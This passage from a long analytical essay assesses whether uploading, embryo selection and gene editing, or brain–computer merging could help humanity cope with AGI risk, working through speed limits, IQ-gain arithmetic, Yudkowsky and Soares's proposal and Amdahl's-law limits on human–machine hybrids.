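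### Whether uploads or AGI would come first

Uploading cannot protect anyone from AGI if it arrives long after AGI does. Yudkowsky thought that AGI would be easier to build than an upload. In his analogy, reported by Sotala and Yampolskiy, it would be much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy throughout. Similarly, people who understood intelligence could build it in whatever form suited their computers, while people uploading a brain might have to reproduce its details, which would take a great deal of computing power.

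Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that somebody who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one that stays up. This analogy fits uploading better than Yudkowsky's bird does, because uploading copies a brain and does not have to keep the original alive. The bird is closer to a person with an implant. The house analogy is also consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's view that emulation needs knowledge of the brain's parts more than a theory of the whole.

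But copying a house is easy only if the copier can see what holds it up. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's nervous system for forty years and still cannot build a working copy. Yudkowsky's analogy also has a weakness, because it assumes that engineers will discover the principles of intelligence before they build an AGI. Developers of large language models trained them on enormous amounts of text without first discovering those principles or copying a brain. This approach has advanced much faster than brain emulation.

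Moravec, who expected AGI to arrive first, thought ordinary uploads would be unable to compete with it because the human mind evolved for a world very different from a computer. If uploads could compete only by becoming very unlike humans, there would be much less reason to start with a human mind.

Sandberg and Bostrom offer some support for Koene's view that uploading is more feasible than safe AGI. They argued that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could measure how far AI research was from success. But emulation may still take longer to achieve. Koene's other claim, that uploading is more reliable, is true if the copy is perfect and the original person was trustworthy. A poor copy of a good person could be dangerous, and its makers might not notice the difference until it had been running for months.

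The LessWrong author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, too soon for human uploads at the present rate of research. An AGI could speed up the remaining research, but the author thinks a human upload would still take at least about a year. Neurons grown for experiments take months to mature, preparing the brain tissue takes weeks, and researchers would want to test the whole method on mice before destroying a human brain.

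### A research team at 100 times normal speed

The argument that uploading could produce more capable researchers requires only a small team. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a plan to upload such a team and run it far faster than everyone else. At 100 times normal speed, each member would experience 100 years in one calendar year, and a team of ten would do 1,000 person-years of work. If the nearest rival was two years behind, the team would have 200 subjective years to find a safe design and much less pressure to cut corners.

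The team would spend some of that time waiting. A laboratory experiment that lasted a month would seem to them to take more than eight years, and a three-month training run for an AI system would seem to take 25. The plan therefore suits mathematics and philosophy better than research that depends on repeated trials. Doubts about consciousness and identity matter less here, because the team could do the work whether or not the uploads were conscious or the same people as the originals.

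The speed itself may be unrealistic. The LessWrong author calculates that one upload would need about 20,000 GPUs, mainly because the details of its connections take up so much memory. The GPUs would have to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time and exchange results before the next update. At 100 times normal speed, they would have one microsecond for each update, which is about how long a single message takes to cross the network and come back. The author thinks five times normal speed is feasible and ten is unlikely.

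At five times normal speed, each uploaded researcher would do five years of work in a calendar year. Twenty copies of one researcher would together do a century of work in that time, but they would need 400,000 GPUs and could not replace one person thinking for a hundred years if each step depended on the last. Sandberg and Bostrom discussed building special-purpose chips, which might raise the maximum speed, but a plan that requires 100 times normal speed cannot assume they will.

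Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the team could gain tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy. Even if the members were honest when chosen, the uploads would have to be accurate enough to preserve their characters, and the members would have to stay honest and sane through a century spent mostly with one another. Making and choosing among copies could also change the team's values. At the end, the members would have to use a safe AGI for everyone's benefit even though they could use it for their own.

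Outsiders would struggle to supervise a team of sped-up uploads. A supervisor who took a weekend off would miss 200 days of the team's work. The supervisor could pause the team to catch up, but each pause would reduce its lead over rivals. Full recordings of the uploads' brains would help only if somebody could interpret them, and the people who made the uploads might have copied the brains without understanding how those brains work.

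The LessWrong author doubts that an upload would deserve more trust than an AI system, because developers can see more of what happens inside an AI and would have put far more effort into testing it. I think this underrates how much people already know about human motives. But that knowledge comes from people who lived at normal speed among others who could restrain them, so it may be a poor guide to how the uploaded team would behave.

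### The danger of brain-inspired AGI

Trying to upload people could make AGI more dangerous. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that before researchers can copy a whole brain faithfully, they may learn enough about how it works to build an AI on similar principles. Such an AI could have the brain's ability to learn without any particular person's motives, and its designers might understand it less well than a machine they had designed from scratch.

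Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the risk probably depends on which discoveries come first. They tentatively thought it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. Scanning first would also leave AI designers with fewer ideas to borrow.

It would be hard to develop uploading without also advancing AI. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers might emulate a brain without learning how it produces intelligence, but they accepted that the work would require some understanding of how its parts function. They also listed AI among the fields that partial results could help. Researchers now study worms and flies to find out which biological details matter, and AI designers could use that kind of knowledge.

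The LessWrong author supports Sotala and Yampolskiy's reply that uploading research might not speed up AGI much. The author estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. Claude wrote most of the appendix that contains this estimate, and an average of one day could include a small chance of a breakthrough that brings AGI forward by years. Still, the effect is probably small while AI developers are making progress without copying the brain.

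Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people support emulation research partly because it could lead to AI with a brain-like architecture, which might be easier to give human values. Whether it would be easier depends on which parts of the brain the designers copied. They would have strong commercial reasons to reproduce the brain's ability to learn and plan, but much weaker ones to reproduce whatever makes people care about each other.

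The reply that neuroscience hardly matters to AI also weakens the case for uploading. If developers can build AGI without brain research, uploading projects will do little to hasten it, but uploads will probably come too late to offer any protection.

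## Biological enhancement and the plan to raise abler researchers

Biological enhancement avoids the hardest part of uploading because it starts with a brain that already works. Drugs and electrical stimulation can change how an adult's brain functions for a few hours. Embryo selection and gene editing act before birth, so they could have much larger effects, but the benefits would have to wait until the child grew up. No biological method would let people think at a computer's speed, and those who recommend these methods to reduce AGI risk mostly hope to produce abler researchers.

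### Drugs and brain stimulation

Healthy people who want to think better mostly try stimulants. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention disorders. Researchers combine trials of these drugs using the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between average scores on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. IQ tests have an SD of 15 points, so a difference of 0.1 would be worth 1.5 IQ points if the drug helped as much on an IQ test as on the trials' tests.

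The effects are small. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials in people who had slept normally. The overall effects were 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, or about two and three IQ points on that generous conversion. Methylphenidate most improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), while modafinil improved people's ability to update what they were holding in memory (0.28). Amphetamine had no detectable effect. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials of single doses and put modafinil's effect at 0.10.

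Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, compared methylphenidate and modafinil with caffeine in a small trial. Methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, but modafinil had no significant effect on performance in any test.

Memory and attention tests may also be a poor guide to research ability. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a harder task, packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Working on a difficult scientific problem is more like this task than like memorising a list of words. On stimulants the volunteers worked harder and moved more items around, but packed less valuable bags. Those who did best on the placebo tended to get worse on the drugs.

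Brain stimulation has a less consistent record. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of weak direct current through the scalp and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) reported modest to moderate gains across 102 studies of alternating current, which pushes brain activity towards a chosen rhythm. Those studies included patients and older people as well as healthy young adults.

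Evolution may explain why simple treatments do so little. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen states a rule he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain and did not, the change probably brings no net benefit to reproduction. A drug that made everyone much cleverer with no drawbacks would be surprising, because a mutation with the same effect should have spread long ago. The rule still leaves room for improvement, because evolution selected only for the number of surviving descendants. A brain that burned more energy might have been a net disadvantage in a famine but would do little harm today. Evolution also removes slightly harmful gene variants slowly, so everybody carries many of them, but some people carry fewer than others, and embryo selection makes use of those differences.

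### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In ordinary IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and transfers one embryo to the womb. For embryo selection, the clinic first takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Thousands of common gene variants each have a tiny statistical association with intelligence. A polygenic score adds up an embryo's variants, weighted by the strength of their associations, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

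The expected gain over a random choice is:

gain = i(n) × s

Here i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, and s is the spread of predicted IQ among siblings, in IQ points. For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54.

The spread, s, depends on how much of the variance in IQ the predictor explains. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. If additive heritability is 0.5, genes whose effects add together account for half of this, or 112.5. Only about half of that genetic variance occurs among siblings, which leaves 56.25, or a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. For a predictor that explains a share R² of the variance in the whole population, the formula is s = 15 × √(R² / 2).

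Choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor would therefore gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the same figure. If the predictor explained only 10 per cent of the variance, the spread of its predictions would be 3.35 points and the gain would be about 5.

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain if the predictor explains 10 per cent |
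|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 8.4 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds less than going from one to ten, so a clinic cannot make up for a weak predictor by producing more embryos. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimates an upper limit for predictors that use common single-letter differences in DNA. These differences explain at least a third of the variance in intelligence scores, which implies a gain of about nine points from selecting among ten embryos.

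Real gains would be lower. Parents with high-scoring genes also tend to provide more books and better schools, so part of a polygenic score's predictive power comes from differences between families, which don't help parents choose among their own embryos. Scores built mostly from people of European ancestry also work less well for everyone else. The best embryo may also fail to implant. If the parents had to use the second best of ten, i(n) would fall from 1.54 to 1.00, and the gain from the weaker predictor would fall from five points to about three.

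Ehud Karavani and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with simulated embryos and real families. With the predictors of the time, they expected selecting the best of ten embryos to add about 2.5 IQ points. They also examined 28 families with an average of ten grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, although height is much easier to predict than intelligence.

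Companies have promised more. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that managers at an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, had claimed a gain of more than six IQ points and would test 100 embryos for up to $50,000. Under the formula, gaining six points with 100 embryos requires a predictor that explains about 5 per cent of the variance after the losses within families. Few couples can produce close to 100 embryos, and with ten the predictor would have to explain nearly 14 per cent.

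By August 2025 two companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were openly selling IQ predictions for embryos, according to The Wall Street Journal. Shai Carmi, who worked on Karavani's study, told the newspaper that parents could expect a gain of three or four IQ points. Nobody can check these figures directly yet, because the children are too young for a reliable IQ test.

A few IQ points per child could still matter to research, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If a whole generation gained five points and IQs varied as much as before, nearly four times as many people would score above 160. But only about one American child in forty is conceived through IVF. If all those children gained five points, the number of people above 160 would rise by only about 7 per cent.

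### Iterated selection and gene editing

Supporters of the plan to produce abler researchers want much larger gains. Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would have a significant but probably not drastic effect over the next 50 years, and that a second technology could amplify it. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Each round would replace a human generation and take perhaps a few months, and no child would be born until after the last round. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that, with an ideal predictor, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by at most 130 points.

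Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before he turned to human enhancement, prefers a related method called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and passes on one set. Scientists would repeat this shuffling in cultured cells and keep the best results, without making an embryo each time. He estimates that if they learned to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could raise a genome's score by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months for about $100,000.

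Raising the score by one SD raises IQ by less than one SD. Existing scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is at least √0.12, or about 0.35. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to a third, so an increase of 10 SDs in the score gives 3.3 SDs of IQ, or 50 points.

This estimate has two weaknesses. Part of the correlation may reflect family background rather than genes, and if a quarter of it did, a quarter of the gain would disappear. The estimate also assumes that gene effects keep adding up far beyond anything scientists have observed, since nobody alive has a score 10 SDs above average. Animal breeding gives this assumption some support: chickens bred for meat in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed on the same feed. But heavy modern chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts, and a brain could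 have similar hidden problems.

Benson-Tilsen aims higher still. He wants many people 7 SDs above average, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, because he thinks the philosophical problems of AGI are too hard for anyone alive today. His estimate of 50 points would cover less than half of that distance. The rest would have to come from exceptional parents, better predictors or more selection. He stops at 7 SDs because he thinks going further would bring needless risk.

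Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck comes after selection, in restoring the chemical marks on a cell's DNA that control which genes are active. An embryo develops properly only if the marks from the egg and sperm follow the right pattern, and cells grown for many generations in a dish lose this pattern. In 2016, Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced live pups, but nobody has a safe way to do this for humans.

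Gene editing could in theory replace selection by writing the desired variants directly into an embryo or stem cell. Since each variant has a tiny effect, an editor would need to make hundreds of changes, and every cut could damage DNA elsewhere. An editor also has to change the right letter of DNA, but scientists often know only that a stretch of DNA is associated with intelligence, not which letter in it matters. Selection avoids this problem because it passes on the whole stretch. Embryo selection reached the market first, as de Araujo expected in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*.

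Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at 2 or 3 SDs, because many of the relevant genes act during childhood and the edits would reach only some of the brain's cells. Getting the editing machinery into billions of neurons is also an unsolved problem.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

Benson-Tilsen estimates that a genetically enhanced child would need 15 to 20 years to grow up before contributing to research. One commenter on his post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* thinks 20 to 25 years is more realistic. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon, Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrived within 15 years.

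He defends the work partly by arguing that methods for enhancing adults would take just as long to develop. Genetics researchers can use data from billions of people who already differ in genes and ability, and they can work on most of the remaining laboratory problems in animals. Someone inventing a treatment for adults has no such data. Each trial might take a year and yield one result, and researchers cannot learn from mice whether the treatment makes a philosopher better at philosophy. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility needed to adjust to a large change.

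His other defence is a calculation. Suppose that in each year before AGI arrives, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, and the chance of reaching year 50 is about 0.5 per cent. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, then having them do so in year 40 instead would reduce the risk of catastrophe by the difference, about one percentage point. With a 5 per cent yearly chance, the reduction would be about five points.

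The arithmetic is right, and a one-point reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth a great deal. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people would succeed once they arrived. It also implies that they would rarely get the chance, because if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, it would already exist by year 40 in more than 98 per cent of possible futures.

Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI may well take longer than this. He argues that AI systems owe most of their abilities to human examples and still learn new things less efficiently than people do. His *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways human intelligence amplification might increase the danger. In a discussion of it, one commenter guessed that strong genetic enhancement was about 50 years away. The reply was that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology in five to ten years, though the children would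 still have to grow up.

### How Yudkowsky came to favour enhancement

Yudkowsky was once sceptical of enhancing humans. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he challenged the common assumption that it would be easier and safer than building Friendly AI, though he did not claim to be certain. He wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found a technique that was easier, safer and strong enough to matter.

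His colleagues at MIRI were also interested in the subject. Carl Shulman co-wrote the embryo selection paper while a research fellow there, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Also in 2013, Muehlhauser considered whether enhancement would make Friendly AI more likely. One argument that it would was that Friendly AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while ordinary clever people could build an unfriendly AI by trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this, and thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not in a race. He added that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI disagreed with some of his views.

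Over the following decade Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about alignment. By 2022 he was half-jokingly urging people to "die with dignity", as Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* recounts. As he lost hope in Friendly AI, he came to see enhancement as more promising. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen describes enhancement as Yudkowsky's main proposal for escaping the danger once AGI has somehow been delayed.

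Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* rejects the parity argument with a "No", but still concludes that "humanity should be augmenting humans". *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that abler people might solve the alignment problem, but only after governments had stopped the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several possible next steps, but say they are very uncertain whether it would work.

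Verdoux gave a more general reason for this hope in *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters* (2010). A dog will never understand quantum mechanics. People might be equally unable to understand some threats to human survival, in which case only a different kind of mind could deal with them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable but that people are too bad at telling when they have solved it. Alchemists, for example, sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. In most fields, failed experiments expose such errors and scientists try again, but a mistaken theory of alignment might kill everyone the first time somebody relied on it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein would notice their own wishful thinking and expect an idea to work only when it does.

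This is a better argument for enhancement than the claim that alignment needs a very high IQ. The ordinary clever people Muehlhauser describes might find a correct solution in a century, but they might also find ten wrong ones first and have no safe way to tell the difference. It is less clear that greater intelligence would help them tell. Brilliant people are often overconfident, and Muehlhauser doubted that rationality reliably improves with IQ above about 140.

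Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer enhanced humans to the AI companies' plan of having AI systems do alignment research. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem the best researchers can't solve would be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They write that humans come "pre-aligned", since the cleverest people have much the same social feelings as everyone else.

### Abler people would work on AGI too

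Some of the enhanced people would build AGI, as Sotala and Yampolskiy objected to Verdoux. If enhancement sped up both kinds of research equally, AGI would still arrive first. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to fear something worse than an equal speed-up.

Researchers who want to make AI more capable can run many experiments at once and see immediately which ones work. They can combine a new training method with dozens of existing designs. Alignment researchers often cannot test their ideas, because the most serious problems may appear only in an actual AGI. Much of their progress comes from learning why an approach will fail, and newcomers have to absorb those lessons before contributing. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests that capability research benefits from many fairly clever people, while alignment benefits mainly from a few extraordinary ones.

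If so, the kind of enhancement now on sale may harm safety more than it helps. Three or four extra IQ points per child would mostly produce more people who are fairly clever, and AI companies would hire many of them at high salaries. The benefits depend on much stronger methods that do not exist.

Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. A beneficial AGI is harder to build than a dangerous one, so extra brainpower should help more with building the beneficial one. Trial and error can also replace understanding when people can accept occasional disasters, but not when the first attempt has to succeed.

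This reply is strongest if ordinary researchers will build AGI anyway. Enhanced people could then make the danger arrive sooner, but they could hardly create it, and they might be the only people able to prevent it. The reply is weaker if AGI still depends on ideas nobody has found, because enhanced people might be the ones who find them.

Benson-Tilsen also applies a "reversal test", which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised for debates about enhancement. Under this test, people who think more intelligence would make the world more dangerous must consider whether less would make it safer. If they think neither change would help, they must explain why the present level happens to be ideal. Some critics can reply that less intelligence would be safer, because a world without exceptional programmers would probably build AGI later. Muehlhauser leaned towards a similar view in 2013. He suspected that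 slower economic growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI, and one of his main worries was the general acceleration from widespread enhancement. Other critics can defend the present level because laws and customs have adapted to it, and a sudden change in either direction would disrupt them.

A further hope is that abler AI researchers would recognise the danger and stop. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who sees the first cases of a pandemic, understands exponential growth and is afraid before everyone else. A large group of obviously brilliant people who refused to build AGI might also make it harder for others to dismiss the warnings. But understanding the danger has not always made people stop. Altman, for example, continued to build AI after warning of a conflict between humans and machines.

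### The plan needs a very long halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted first because they think enhanced researchers could not win a race against it. The researchers would need "a significant number of years or decades" to solve alignment. On an optimistic estimate, the genetic methods would take five years to develop and the first children would take another 15 to grow up, so the halt would have to last 20 years before the work began. If biology progressed more slowly and the research took a few decades, the halt could easily have to last 60 years.

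Enhancement might undermine such a halt. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes research that applies enormous computing power to existing methods from research that looks for new principles. Governments can find large data centres by their demand for electricity and chips, but they cannot easily find a theorist with a home computer. Very clever people would make the most difference in difficult theory, so each enhanced generation could make a ban harder to enforce by finding ways to build AGI with less equipment.

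Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhancement would also make a halt to AGI development easier to accept. Developers justify AGI by promising cures and abundance, and a society with many brilliant scientists might get those things without AGI. He presumes this effect would be fairly small, since many developers also want money or status.

A world that could halt for sixty years to wait for enhanced researchers might not need them, since Muehlhauser allowed ordinary researchers 50 to 150 years. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that time alone would not make people better at recognising a wrong theory. Benson-Tilsen questions the point of a pause that nobody uses to prepare a permanent solution, comparing it to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. That is a good reason to start early on several possible solutions, but it does not show that enhancement is the best of them. Yudkowsky and Soares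 themselves advise against relying on enhancement alone.

People who dislike enhancement can still support the plan's first step, which is to stop AI development. Truthdig's article connects the proposal with eugenics, and many parents would refuse to choose children by predicted IQ. Yudkowsky and Soares say they will gladly work with such people on the first step and argue about enhancement afterwards.

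### Intelligence without better motives

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Persson and Savulescu argued for moral enhancement on the grounds that it is easier to harm people than to help them. They later gave the example of a driver, who could kill several pedestrians on any day but seldom has a chance to save that many. As weapons become cheaper, a few malicious people may be enough to destroy everyone. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means if necessary.

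Benson-Tilsen's surgeon example illustrates the same fact, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks extra ability mostly helps people who are trying to do something difficult and good, while Persson and Savulescu worry about the few who are trying to cause great harm, which is easier. Their worry applies more to engineered diseases than to AGI, since a developer can cause a catastrophe with an AGI without wishing anyone harm. Greater altruism would not correct a mistake in a machine's goals, although it might make developers less willing to risk other people's lives.

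The hormone oxytocin once looked like a possible means of moral enhancement because it seemed to make people more trusting, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that it also made them favour their own group over outsiders. The philosopher John Harris objected to the whole approach. He argued that people become better mainly by understanding the consequences of their actions, so cognitive enhancement is already a kind of moral enhancement. He also argued that a treatment that left people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom.

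Commenters on Benson-Tilsen's work doubt that intelligence brings good judgement. One pointed out that several million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none work on the dangers of AI. Benson-Tilsen takes the concern seriously and compares a cleverer but no wiser humanity to a three-year-old with an adult's strength. He answers that judgement is itself a difficult mental task that abler people might do better, and that finding out how to make society wiser would also need brainpower.

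Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to fear that a group of enhanced people might seize power. They think the danger is manageable if the group's members are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. These conditions suit adults, whose character others can observe before enhancing them. But the methods most likely to work apply to embryos, and nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. An institution could choose the kindest once the enhanced people had grown up, but the others would be just as clever and free to work elsewhere.

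Benson-Tilsen expects many people to be enhanced and thinks that restricting enhancement to the virtuous would be impractical and wrong. He relies instead on numbers large enough that some enhanced people should have wisdom and persistence by chance, even if these traits are harder to produce than intelligence. If one in a hundred had the character the work requires, 10,000 enhanced children would yield 100 suitable researchers. AI companies could try to hire the other 9,900, who would be just as intelligent.

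## Whether enhanced humans could keep pace with machines

The parity argument holds only if enhanced humans can stay level with AGI for as long as an AGI might do harm. Whether they can depends on when enhancement begins, how fast it improves, and whether it reaches a limit. Fast improvement can make up for a late start, but not for a limit too low to match AGI.

### The years before a brain link

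Kurzweil's version is the easiest to test because he gives dates. In the 2024 radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* on Science Friday, he stood by his 1999 prediction that a computer will be able to do anything a person can by 2029, and said it would probably happen sooner. He expects people to connect their brains to remote computers in the 2030s. He told The Guardian the same year that intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045.

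On this timetable, machines reach human level between one and ten years before anyone merges with them. Kurzweil says the computing power you can buy for a given price doubles every year. If the link arrived in 2035, six doublings would have given machines 64 times the computing power for the same money, while people still had ordinary brains. Machines that could improve their own software, as Good expected, might gain much more.

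Somebody has to keep the machines safe during those years. Asked whether AI might get out of hand, Kurzweil called for more guidelines, modelled on the meetings at Asilomar in California where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. He also relied on companies' fear of liability, and thought developers put more effort into avoiding problems than into creating new products. None of these measures involves enhancement. His plan therefore works only if AGI has good goals, or people can control it, for up to ten years before merging can help. If people managed that, they would have much less need to merge for safety.

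The gap would close if AGI came later or the link came earlier. Kurzweil based his 2029 date on a graph of computing power per dollar and an estimate that human abilities need about a trillion calculations per second, so the date could easily be wrong. An early link looks less likely, since the best implants today carry about as much information as a computer mouse.

### How much thinking has to pass through the brain

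Kurzweil once put a limit on how long merging would work. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, he called it unrealistic to keep up with AI through genetic engineering, because a brain built from DNA would stay slow even if gene therapy could improve adults. He agreed with Hawking about direct brain links and proposed tiny robots that would communicate wirelessly with neurons throughout the brain. But he said even these would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. Sotala and Yampolskiy read this as a concession that merging is a temporary measure. Combined with his later dates, this limit would leave merging useful for ten to twenty years.

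He reasoned that the machine part of a hybrid mind would keep growing while the biological part stayed the same. He cited Moravec's view that such a mind would eventually be more than 99.999 per cent nonbiological. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued from the same premise that merging is pointless. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that the biological part would become so insignificant that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AGI.

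If a human brain merged with a machine, the brain's share of their combined capacity could quickly become tiny. If the machine part starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles every year, the brain would supply less than 0.1 per cent of the total after ten years and less than 0.001 per cent after 17 years.

Kurzweil did not regard this as a defeat, because he saw the machine part as a product of human thought and the next step in evolution. De Garis thought it might not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. People who want to keep control of their future have more reason to worry. For them, how often the machine part has to wait for the brain matters more than the brain's share of total capacity, because a small part of a mind can direct a much larger one.

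Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / k)

Here b is the share of the original working time spent on work that the brain has to do, and k is how many times faster the machine part works than the brain. Suppose a task would take an ordinary person ten hours, and one hour of that work has to happen in the brain. A machine part that is 1,000 times faster does the other nine hours of work in 32 seconds. The whole task still takes just over an hour, so the hybrid works about 9.9 times faster than the ordinary person. An AGI that ran at the machine's speed throughout would finish in 36 seconds.

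| Share of the work that passes through the brain | Speed-up of the hybrid | Lead of a machine working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 500 times |
| 10 per cent | 9.9 times | 101 times |
| 1 per cent | 91 times | 11 times |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 times | 2 times |

Better machines would barely help the hybrid. If a tenth of the work stays in the brain, even an infinitely fast machine part could make the hybrid at most ten times faster than the brain alone, while a machine working alone would keep getting faster. To stay within a factor of two of the AGI in this example, the person could contribute only 36 seconds of thought to a ten-hour task. In that time, a person could choose a goal or approve a plan, but could not follow the reasoning behind the plan.

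Competition would push the human part of a hybrid to contribute even less. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how ordinary software has already reduced people's role in this way. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. Some air-defence systems give their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A merged person who stopped to think would be at the same disadvantage as a trader who insisted on checking every order.

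A person could save only a little time by thinking about the next task while the machine part worked on the current one. If every task needs an hour in the brain, the hybrid can finish at most one task an hour, which is ten times the ordinary rate instead of 9.9.

The hybrid has a much better chance of keeping pace in physical work. If half of a project is an experiment that nobody can speed up, and a tenth of it must still pass through the brain, the hybrid would take only about 20 per cent longer than the AGI, because both would spend most of their time waiting. Enhanced humans might therefore keep up in medicine or construction while falling far behind in hacking, finance and AI research, where an AGI could do a great deal of harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even an AGI no cleverer than people could beat any one person at an intellectual task with a time limit if it thought twice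 as fast, other things being equal.

The brain would be less of a bottleneck if the added parts worked the way it does. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer de Garis by suggesting an artificial extension that has the brain's own architecture and gradually becomes part of it, so that more and more of the person's thinking could happen in the extension. Uploading would remove the biological part altogether, although Moravec doubted that ordinary uploads could compete with machines. In both cases people would keep up by moving their thinking out of the brain, so the plan would depend on how much of the person was preserved in the move.

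### Comparing neurons with task lengths

Nobody has measured how quickly enhanced people improve, because no group of substantially enhanced people exists. The closest long-running measure is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once, which limits what a brain–computer interface can read. Stevenson and Kording (2011) found in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades.

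According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Stevenson and Kording plotted the largest recordings of each period from 56 studies and estimated that the number of neurons recorded at once doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 within 15 years. The prediction has largely come true, thanks to Neuropixels probes, thin strips of silicon with thousands of recording sites.

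Later estimates suggest somewhat faster growth. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a more recent estimate of six from Stevenson himself. That paper's own analysis of recordings since 1990 finds a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and only 1.6 years for imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope. But imaging is hard to use in people because researchers have to put a glowing substance into the neurons and then see it through living tissue.

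Both methods are a long way from recording whole brains. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain might take between two decades and a century. If the number of neurons that electrodes can record doubles every six years, going from 1,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take nearly 160 years. A useful merger might require recording far fewer neurons, but nobody knows how many.

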